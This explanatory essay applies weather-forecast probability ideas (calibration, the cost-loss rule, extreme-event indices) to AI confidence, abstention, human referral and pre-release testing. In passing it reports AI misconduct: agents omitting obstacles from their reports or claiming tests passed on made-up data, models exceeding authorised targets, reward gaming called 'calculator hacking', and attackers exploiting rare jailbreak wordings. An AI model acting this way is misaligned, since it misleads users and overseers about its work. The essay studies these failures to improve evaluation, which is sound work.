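Meteorologists learned that a "30% chance of rain" needs a stated place and time period, because readers otherwise assume their own. An AI system's "90% confident" is even vaguer. It may refer to whether the answer is correct, whether the source is reliable or, if the system carries out tasks, whether the task is finished.

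The probability that a source is accurate can differ considerably from the probability that an answer based on it is right. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a medical guideline is accurate, a 95% chance that the model has read it correctly, and a 90% chance that it applies to the patient. If the answer depends on all three and they are independent, it has an 81% chance of being right (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90). A reader who sees "95%" beside the source and applies it to the answer will be 14 percentage points too confident.

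*A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4o to turn hourly forecasts into written reports, each with a "self-assessed confidence level". The paper doesn't define what the confidence refers to, which could be the temperature, the rain or the explanation of an approaching front. The system also worked from a single forecast instead of an ensemble, so it had no direct measure of how uncertain the weather was. The researchers left measuring the accuracy of the forecasts to future work, but even with those measurements, nobody could check the confidence levels without a defined event.

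Here is a poor answer to an invented engineering question, whether an existing roof beam can carry a new 800 kg air-conditioning unit:

> The beam should be fine. I am 90% confident, but please consult a qualified engineer.

A better answer would be:

> There is about a 90% chance that the beam meets the building code's limits on strength and sagging with the 800 kg unit in place. The main doubt is the grade of steel, which the drawings don't give. If it is the weaker grade common at the time, the beam fails the strength check. Testing a small sample of the steel would settle this.

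In the second answer, the 90% applies to something an engineer can check. The answer also includes what could be wrong and how to find out. If the company that runs the system records such answers and their outcomes, it can add how often the system's 90% answers about beams have been right, a figure the model can't supply from its own text.

### When a language model writes the forecast

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service write technical texts called Area Forecast Discussions, which explain the expected weather and often how confident the forecasters are. In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models could write these discussions from the output of WeatherNext 2, Google's machine-learned forecasting system. They collected 7,732 discussions by human forecasters from 13 offices and kept two offices out of the training data for testing.

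The generated texts contained only about 14% of the two- and three-digit numbers in the human forecasters' versions. Reinforcement learning raised the score for professional vocabulary from 0.32 to 0.62 but did not change the share of matching numbers.

Most of the missing numbers were probably absent from the model's input, which covered a single forecast time, while the human texts covered several days. The measure is also crude, because it counts a gust of 40 mph as a match for a temperature of 40°F.

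A second test checks whether the text is faithful to the input, but it is easy to pass. For temperature, a text gets full marks if any number in it is within 3°F of the input. A text that mentions 45, 50, 55 and 60 would pass for any temperature from 42 to 63°F.

Models can add details as well as lose them. In a printed example for Louisville, Kentucky, the model's reasoning includes a low-pressure system over the Ozarks, hundreds of miles away. The input described conditions only at Louisville, so the model apparently had no data on the Ozarks. The detail may have been true, but a reader couldn't tell that it didn't come from the forecast.

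The input included the ensemble's spread, but none of the scores measured whether the text mentioned it, so a model could leave out the uncertainty without lowering its score. No forecasters reviewed the texts. Larger models might do better.

The wording of a forecast can also fail to match its data. *Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that gave a forecast for Manila the keyword "warm_anomaly", and acknowledges that this keyword is ambiguous when the highest temperatures are slightly below the long-term average. An ordinary program could check such labels, and every number in the text, against the forecast data before anyone reads the text.

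### Reports by agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Its user often reads only the final report. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, and the agent corrects none of its mistakes, the whole task has only a 67% chance of success (0.98²⁰). High confidence in the last step is therefore weak evidence that the whole task succeeded.

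A report can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a user asks an agent to test a program on a customer's data, but the file is missing. The agent makes up sample data, runs the tests and reports "All tests passed." The report is true, but it doesn't mention that the program was never tested on the customer's data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior in a section called "Blocker Deception".

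OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models had often detected the obstacle but left it out of the report, since instructions could hardly have helped otherwise.

When an AI agent's report doesn't mention obstacles, readers can't tell whether there were none or the agent left them out, just as a blank on the National Weather Service's website could mean a 0% or a 10% chance of rain. Requiring an entry for obstacles, even if it is "none", removes the ambiguity. Developers can then compare the entry with the log of what the agent did, which makes omissions easier to measure than most errors in a chatbot's answers, which have no such record.

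### The case against constant hedging

If a developer adds the same warning to every answer, the warning can't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user has time to check 20. If all 100 carry the same warning, the user can only pick 20 at random and will find four mistakes on average. If the model instead hedges 12 of its wrong answers and eight of its right ones, the user can check the 20 hedged answers and will find 12 mistakes.

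Constant hedging may benefit the provider more than the user. Users may blame the provider for a confident wrong answer, but the provider loses little when they spend time on needless checks. "Please consult a doctor" leaves the reader responsible without suggesting what to ask the doctor. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives this kind of hedge two points out of five. For full marks, an answer must separate what is established from what is only probable or possible, explain the main doubts and, where relevant, suggest a next step.

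The argument that readers tune out constant warnings is stronger than the evidence for it. In the experiment with randomly placed hedges, first-person hedges improved participants' accuracy even though the hedges carried no information. But participants answered only eight questions in about 20 minutes, so we can't tell whether they would still take notice after seeing the same phrase for months.

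The drawback of specific warnings is that they make answers longer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone increases readers' confidence. A sensible compromise is to put the general warning in the interface and hedge in the answer only when there is more doubt than usual, giving the reason in one sentence. The provider can check whether its hedges are informative by comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers. If the two are equally accurate, the hedges don't help users choose what to check.

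## From a probability to a decision

Whether a 10% chance of frost, or of a wrong answer, justifies precautions depends on the money or effort they take and how much harm they prevent. Both differ from one user to the next.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a grower can protect an orchard from frost at a cost of 10, in any currency, and would lose 100 if frost struck unprotected trees. Call the cost C, the loss L and the probability of frost p. Protecting costs C whatever the weather. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when

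p × L > C, or p > C/L

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is 10/100 here, so the grower should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. The 17% threshold in LeClerc's road-salting game came from the same rule ($1,000 ÷ $6,000). Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the cost-loss model to the early twentieth century.

The rule gives good decisions only if the probabilities are calibrated. When The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. A user following the rule who could pay 10 to prevent a loss of 100 would have paid every time, though the expected loss was only 5.5. Over the 4,930 such forecasts in Bickel and Kim's audit, that user would have spent about 22,000 more than the protection saved.

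Many other users would have lost nothing. Someone with a ratio of 3% should protect at both 5.5% and 20%, and someone with a ratio of 40% should protect at neither. A miscalibrated probability leads to a wrong decision only if the user's ratio lies between the stated probability and the true one.

### What a forecast is worth

Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, applied this model to ECMWF's ensemble. The potential economic value of a forecast is the share of the possible savings that it delivers:

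value = (expense with base rate − expense with forecast) ÷ (expense with base rate − expense with perfect forecast)

Someone who knows only the base rate either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. In the earlier example of 100 February days, the forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain on 20 days, of which 16 were wet, and 5% on the other 80, of which four were wet. If protection costs 10 a day and a wet day without it costs 100, a user with only the base rate protects every day and pays 10 a day. With perfect forecasts, the user would protect only on the 20 wet days, for an average of 2 a day. With the actual forecasts, the user protects on the 20 days with an 80% chance of rain and loses 100 on each of the four other wet days, for an average of 6 a day. The value of the forecasts is (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 2), or 50%.

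The table repeats this for other users with a loss of 100. Some obey a single yes-or-no warning, which the forecaster issues on the 80% days, and others apply the cost-loss rule to the probabilities.

| Cost of protecting | Value if the user obeys the warning | Value if the user applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −67% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 75% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% |
| 90 | −100% | 0% |

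The forecasts are equally good for everyone, but they are worth a great deal to the user with a cost of 20 and nothing to the first and last users. The first user protects every day because even a 5% risk is too high, while the last never protects because even 80% is too low. Both would do worse by following the warning than by ignoring it. No other threshold would suit everyone either. Including the 5% days, for example, would mean a warning every day.

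Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined ECMWF's single forecast, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The ensemble's probabilities were worth more to every user who could benefit and were useful over a much wider range of ratios.

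The few studies of real businesses found low ratios: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel, and 0.125 for gritting roads. Businesses like these need to know about small risks, which a yes-or-no forecast of the most likely weather leaves out.

An average score can hide a forecast's benefit to some users. According to Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, the Brier skill score equals the average value for users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1. For forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened 2% of the time, the ensemble's skill score was only 0.06, but users with very low ratios got up to about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

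### Warnings that include the impact

A public warning can't use each person's cost-loss ratio, but it can account for how bad the weather would be. Since 2011 the UK Met Office has set the colour of its warnings from a grid of likelihood against impact. Only severe impacts that are very likely get a red warning. A yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely.

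This is roughly the p × L side of the rule, with the loss averaged over the public, and it leaves out the cost of acting. A commuter can work from home at almost no cost, while a festival organiser may lose a year's income by cancelling, so the same yellow warning may justify action by one and not the other. Publishing the likelihood and the impact separately, as the Met Office does, also helps because the same colour can represent two quite different situations.

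### Agreeing on the threshold beforehand

Aid agencies have traditionally raised money after a disaster. In forecast-based funding, also called anticipatory action, they agree in advance which forecast will trigger a payment, how much it will be, and what it will be spent on, so that nobody has to argue about an uncertain forecast while a river is rising.

The United Nations used this approach on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. It would start preparations if a global flood ensemble, driven by ECMWF's weather forecasts, gave a chance above 50% of a flood large enough to occur about once in five years. It would release payments if a national forecast, about five days ahead, predicted that the river would rise 0.85 metres above its official danger level. The forecasts met both conditions, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households before severe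 flooding occurred.

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the payments. Households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, had lost fewer assets and had taken on less high-cost debt. The study compared them with similar households that had not been paid, rather than a randomised control group, so other differences may explain part of the benefit.

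One successful payout can't show whether 50% was the right threshold. That threshold is high compared with the cost-loss ratios of orchards and airlines, and cash still helps a poor household if the flood never comes. But the fund can spend its money only once, and a worse flood may come next year. Two triggers make sense under the cost-loss rule because preparing costs little, so it can start while the flood is still quite uncertain.

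### False alarms

A user with a ratio of 10% who acts on calibrated forecasts of 11% will act in vain about eight times out of nine. Protecting was still the cheaper choice on average, so these false alarms are not mistakes. But Richardson's results assume that the consequences of acting stay the same over time, which may not be true of public warnings. If people stop responding after several false alarms, each one makes later warnings less effective, so the threshold for a warning should be higher.

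The evidence that false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings is mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people than otherwise expected in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

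The first study measured deaths, which matter more than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The second relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, which may be inaccurate. Together, the studies justify some concern about false alarms, but they don't justify withholding warnings of serious risks.

The National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) describes a related dilemma with urgent tornado warnings. Including uncertainty might confuse people and delay their response. But people who remember false alarms already discount warnings using their own estimates of the uncertainty, which may be far off. The council therefore suggests including at least some consistent information about confidence.

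### The same rule for an AI system's answers

A language model that is unsure can answer and risk being wrong, or it can abstain by saying "I don't know". Abstaining protects the user from a mistake but also withholds an answer that might have been right. Ordinary tests give no credit for it, so they reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech proposed putting a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and scoring the reply as follows:

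- right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

This is the cost-loss rule with an error in place of the frost. Take t = 75%, where a wrong answer loses 3 points. Compared with the best result, a right answer worth 1 point, abstaining always costs 1 point and a wrong answer costs 4. The cost-loss ratio is 1/4, so the model should abstain when the chance of error is above 25%. For any t, the cost is 1 and the loss is 1/(1 − t), which gives a ratio of 1 − t. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

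In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also tested how scoring affects a simple precaution, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The precaution lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, because the model sometimes withheld a right answer. When the instructions instead offered half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty for errors, the precaution raised the model's score, calculated with that penalty, from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a precaution that many users would want.

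### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues told four leading models from late 2025 to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At 75% and 90%, without the precaution, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Models may respond even less if they have to work out the threshold themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models only the penalty for an error, from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, answering is better than abstaining only above 99% confidence, yet the models almost never abstained. The researchers then applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with high penalties, this improved all ten scores, but they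 all remained below zero because the stated confidence was too high.

Other evidence suggests that models use some internal signal of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) located a pattern of activity in Google's Gemma 3 27B that differed between confident and unconfident answers. When they strengthened or reversed this pattern while the model worked, it abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7% at the highest. When they gave models an explicit confidence threshold, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose.

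But the wording mattered a great deal. An instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o also abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, so even a random guess had a 25% chance of being right, and the model should have answered every question.

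Moon's own experiment shows that models can abstain often without obeying the threshold. It tested three training stages of each of four small open models on short factual questions. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold, so a tester who saw only the 91% could wrongly conclude that they were careful.

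The models estimated their own accuracy poorly, but even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right, their decisions barely changed with the threshold. The main tests covered only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The simplest remedy is to get a probability from the model and apply the threshold with an ordinary program, which can compare two numbers reliably. This worked for Wu and colleagues, who had found that putting a threshold in the question had little effect on their model. When they trained the model to output its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards, wrong answers fell quickly as the threshold rose.

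Moon did the same without retraining the models, by correcting their P(True) values with isotonic regression. The table shows the average results when the correction used questions of the same kind.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The program answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But when Moon fitted the correction to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included more obscure subjects, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than if it had never answered. The correction has to be fitted to the kind of questions the system will be asked.

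Without a correction, a threshold can fail badly even on a leading model. In Sánchez's financial-document audit, a 90% threshold would have let through every answer that GPT-5.6 Sol gave from the relevant documents, but only 82.9% of them were right. With the matching penalty of 9 points per error, the average score would have been −0.71.

Stated confidence may also measure the wrong thing. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models choose an answer and then decide whether to give it to an imaginary user. Confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A threshold on stated confidence partly selects the answers the model was already inclined to give.

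### Referral to a human

Instead of abstaining, an AI system can pass a doubtful case to a person. Reviewers don't catch every mistake, so this calls for Richardson's general version of the rule, which divides the cost of acting by the loss that acting prevents. Suppose a review costs $20, a mistake costs $1,000, and the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes. Reviewing a mistaken case then prevents an average loss of $800, so referral is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 20 ÷ 800, or 2.5%. The system should handle a case alone only if it is more than 97.5% likely to be right, and showing that a model's 97.5% can be trusted takes many checked cases.

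The best recent evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, an AI system gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, report that this reduced readings by 44%. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group that had the usual two readings, with only slightly more false positives.

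The higher detection rate doesn't come from the referral rule alone, because the radiologists also saw the AI system's scores and its marks on suspicious areas. A better test of the rule is how many cancers it missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so fewer second readings did not lead to more missed cancers. But a human still read every image, so the trial doesn't show that the AI system could safely handle low-risk cases alone.

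A pilot in Utah instead reduces human review as the number of patients grows. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

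This schedule depends on how many patients the system has treated, whereas the Swedish one depends on the risk in each case. Counting patients is a reasonable way to start, because nobody can set a sensible threshold before knowing how often the system is wrong. But 100 patients are not many. If 3% of prescriptions were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance that the first 100 contained no mistakes. The schedule also gives an unusual case no more attention than a routine one. The pilot limits possible harm in another way, by letting the system choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

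If doctors review only the cases that a system finds doubtful, nobody learns whether its confident decisions are right. A random sample of confident decisions, like Utah's weekly check, supplies the outcomes needed to keep the threshold accurate.

### When one ratio is not enough

Real decisions usually offer more than two choices, and the same calculation extends easily to them. Suppose a flood would cost a shop 100. Sandbags cost 5 and halve the loss, while moving the stock costs 20 and prevents all of it. If the probability of a flood is p, the average cost is 100p for doing nothing, 5 + 50p for sandbags and 20 for moving the stock. Doing nothing is cheapest when the chance of flooding is below 10%, sandbags are cheapest from 10 to 30%, and moving the stock is cheapest above 30%. With two thresholds instead of one, the shopkeeper needs the probability even more than before.

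Some users also shouldn't aim to minimize their average loss. If a single loss of 100 would bankrupt the orchard, the grower may sensibly protect at 5% instead of 10%. Richardson sets the user's threshold at the probability of disaster that would make them indifferent between paying for protection and taking the risk. Finding this threshold doesn't require putting a price on every outcome.

If a reviewer has time for only 20 cases a day and 60 exceed the threshold, the threshold isn't enough to choose which 20 to check. When cases take about equally long to check, the reviewer should start with those that have the highest expected loss, which is the probability of a mistake times its cost. A 5% chance of a $10,000 mistake (an expected loss of $500) comes before a 40% chance of a $100 mistake ($40). A model's confidence can provide only the probability, so someone who knows the work has to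 estimate the cost.

Duties are the hardest to include in the decision rule. The rule minimises the total of review costs and harm from mistakes, regardless of who bears them. A company that pays for reviews but bears little of the harm will calculate a high ratio of cost to loss and refer too few cases, even with perfectly calibrated probabilities. A patient may also have a right to see a doctor that doesn't depend on any probability. Such duties can be treated as fixed limits on the rule. For example, a hospital could require a doctor's approval for every opioid prescription and use the probability of error to decide how to spend the remaining review time.

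## Rare events and questions without a track record

A weather service can check its rain probabilities because it rains often. If each of the 734 stations in Bickel and colleagues' audit reports on two 12-hour periods a day, they produce more than half a million outcomes a year. But an AI failure that kills people or ruins a company may not have happened even once before somebody has to decide whether to release the system.

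### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability of failure, p, in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. After n clean trials, therefore,

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million such trials, and a chatbot with that failure rate would still fail 1,000 times a day if it answered a billion requests a day. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

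AI developers now report failure rates of zero too. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. But even if a model had no failures in 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be 3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

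The 3/n rule leaves out anything the tester knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses how to include such knowledge. A tester who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible should estimate 0.33% after 300 clean trials. If experience with similar systems already suggested 0.01%, and the tester gives that experience as much weight as 10,000 trials, the estimate after the same 300 trials is 0.0097%. The tests barely changed the estimate, so anyone who relies on it is relying on the tester's experience.

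There may also be kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 80 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 trials, the estimate is 8%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often a developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough.

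In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%. The bound also gives a trivial new bug the same weight as a disastrous one.

### Making do with few outcomes

Meteorologists have a similar shortage of outcomes for extreme weather. ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index works around this shortage by comparing today's ensemble with the model's climate, which is the range of weather in its reforecasts for the same place, season and lead time. ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index* explains that a probability alone isn't enough, because a 30% chance of more than 20 mm of rain in six hours in July would be extreme in Cairo but not in New Delhi.

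To calculate the index, find the rank of each ensemble member in the model's climate and call it q, so that q is 0.9 for a value above 90% of the climate. The index is the average over all members of

(4/π) × arcsin(√q) − 1

A member at the climate median contributes 0, one at the 90th percentile contributes 0.59, and one at the 99th contributes 0.87. The index ranges from −1 to +1. ECMWF takes magnitudes between 0.5 and 0.8 as a sign that unusual weather is likely, and magnitudes above 0.8 as a sign of very unusual or extreme weather.

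The calculation doesn't require any past disasters. It can also identify an exceptional day when the model always produces too little heavy rain, because the model's climate has the same fault as its forecast. But an index of 0.8 is not an 80% probability, and because the index is an average, it can be low even when there is a small risk of extreme weather. If 40 of 50 members are in the middle of the model's climate and the other ten exceed everything in it, the index is only 0.2. ECMWF therefore publishes a companion index, the Shift of Tails, which is positive when at least 10% of the members exceed the climate's 99th percentile. Extreme weather can also be harmless, as in a EUMeTrain training presentation's example of 2 mm of rain in a desert.

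A developer could similarly flag any session in which an agent deleted more files, or requested more access, than in 99% of comparable sessions. This would help with failures that are larger versions of something common. A flood comes from more of the rain that falls every month, but nobody knows whether a catastrophic AI failure would be an extreme case of anything developers now measure.

Meteorologists can also pool records from several regions. Forty similar towns with 30 years of records each provide 1,200 town-years, enough to include about 12 storms of a size that hits each town once a century. But one storm can hit many towns. If the correlation between towns is 0.2, the effective-number formula used earlier for AI models reduces the 40 towns to about 4.5, and the 1,200 town-years to 136. Pooling AI incidents across companies would need the same correction, because models from different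 companies share many of their errors.

For events rarer than any in the record, hydrologists fit a curve to the largest floods and extend it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the same method to language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request usually still has a small probability of complying. The researchers calculated this probability for every request in a test and looked at the ten highest. They found that if P is the highest probability expected among n requests, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln P by roughly the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds, and the last two rows are forecasts.

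| Requests | Highest probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests. That margin is wide, but a tester who only counted failures might have seen none. The method assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will receive after release.

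### Climate models and the IPCC's two scales

Nobody can score a climate projection for 2100 in time to use the result. Running one model many times would not reveal the errors that all its runs share, so researchers compare several dozen models from different institutes. They call this collection an "ensemble of opportunity" because it consists of whatever models the institutes happened to build. Many of the models share code, and nobody chose them to cover the full range of plausible errors.

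In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, allowed for errors outside its ensemble of models. Under the highest-emissions scenario, the middle 90% of models warmed by 2.6 to 4.8°C between 1986–2005 and the last two decades of this century. The IPCC called this range "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, rather than giving it a probability of 90%.

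The IPCC states likelihood and confidence separately because two equal probabilities can rest on very different evidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, expressed in set terms such as "very likely" (90 to 100%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%). Confidence is a judgement, from very low to very high, of how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2 to 5°C of eventual warming, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one.

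Many readers misunderstand the likelihood terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people what probabilities sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report conveyed. The answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended, even when people could consult the official definitions. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same tendency in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Putting the numerical range beside the term in the sentence helped in both studies.

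These studies tested likelihood. Confidence is also harder to verify, because no later observation can show that "medium" was the right word for the evidence available in 2021.

### Should forecasters withhold the number?

Some researchers think a precise probability is misleading when there is little evidence. In *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, Lawson (2026) compares a statistician who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads after 100 flips with a pundit who, out of ignorance, gives 50:50 odds on a match between two obscure teams that have never met.

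Lawson proposes rating how compatible each outcome is with the evidence, from 0 to 1, without requiring the ratings to add up to 1. The gap between the highest rating and 1 measures ignorance. His main example uses the US Storm Prediction Center's risk categories for severe thunderstorms. The table shows one forecast, his conversion of it into probabilities, and the result of simply rescaling the ratings to add up to 100%.

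| | None | Marginal | Slight | Enhanced | Moderate | High | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lawson's conversion | 2% | 9% | 18% | 27% | 4% | 0% | 40% |
| Simple rescaling | 4% | 15% | 30% | 44% | 7% | 0% | – |

The 40% assigned to "ignorance" gives users a reason to look for other advice, which the rescaled forecast does not. But "ignorance" can never be the observed weather, so Lawson's version gets a worse logarithmic score than the rescaled one for every outcome it treats as possible. A forecaster who wanted the best score would therefore claim no ignorance. Lawson acknowledges that these forecasts still lack a proper scoring rule of their own, and has demonstrated the method only on 800 invented days.

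The usual reply is that people have to act anyway, and their actions imply a probability. Under the cost-loss rule, someone who turns down a precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is acting as though the risk were below 1%.

This is true, but it implies a limit rather than a precise figure. If the evidence is compatible with any risk from 0.5 to 5%, people with a cost-loss ratio below 0.5% should act and those above 5% should not. Only the people in between need a sharper estimate. They have to choose anyway, and a published best guess gives them a starting point and gives others something to dispute. Publishing the guess with its range and the quality of the evidence therefore seems better than withholding it.

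### Where AI differs from the weather

Forecasters can usually check a gauge to see whether it rained, though they have occasionally disagreed about what counts as rain. Lawyers can disagree about whether a chatbot's summary of a contract is right. For common failures, a developer can have a cheap automatic grader do most of the marking and a more reliable one audit a sample. With this method, Li and colleagues needed 896 reliable labels instead of 3,045, but they had to run 8,943 sessions to get the same guarantee.

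Detecting rare failures requires a much more accurate grader. If one session in 1,000 is a failure and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about one flag in 11 is correct, even if the grader catches every failure. Auditing more cases also won't settle disagreements among experts about the right answer.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much it matters for OpenAI's models when real use differs from the tests. They took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of these replies that showed a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast, and compared it with the rate after release.

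When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the researchers predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Their worst miss was on "calculator hacking", their name for a way of gaming the training reward. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

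Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of this problem for common misbehaviour. OpenAI has since used the method to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave in its own coding work. The method can't do much about very rare failures. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, the same figure the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 clean conversations.

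**Attackers who adapt.** If one wording in 100,000 gets a model to give dangerous instructions, ordinary users will rarely find it, but an attacker who does can use it every time and publish it for others. The failure rate measured before release is then a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt, and Li and colleagues call the general problem "hopeless" if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next. Li and colleagues' own bound works because the chance of meeting an unseen kind of failure can only fall as testers see more kinds. Testers who imitate attackers can prove that a weakness exists, but 300 failed attacks don't show that a cleverer attacker will succeed less than 1% of the time.

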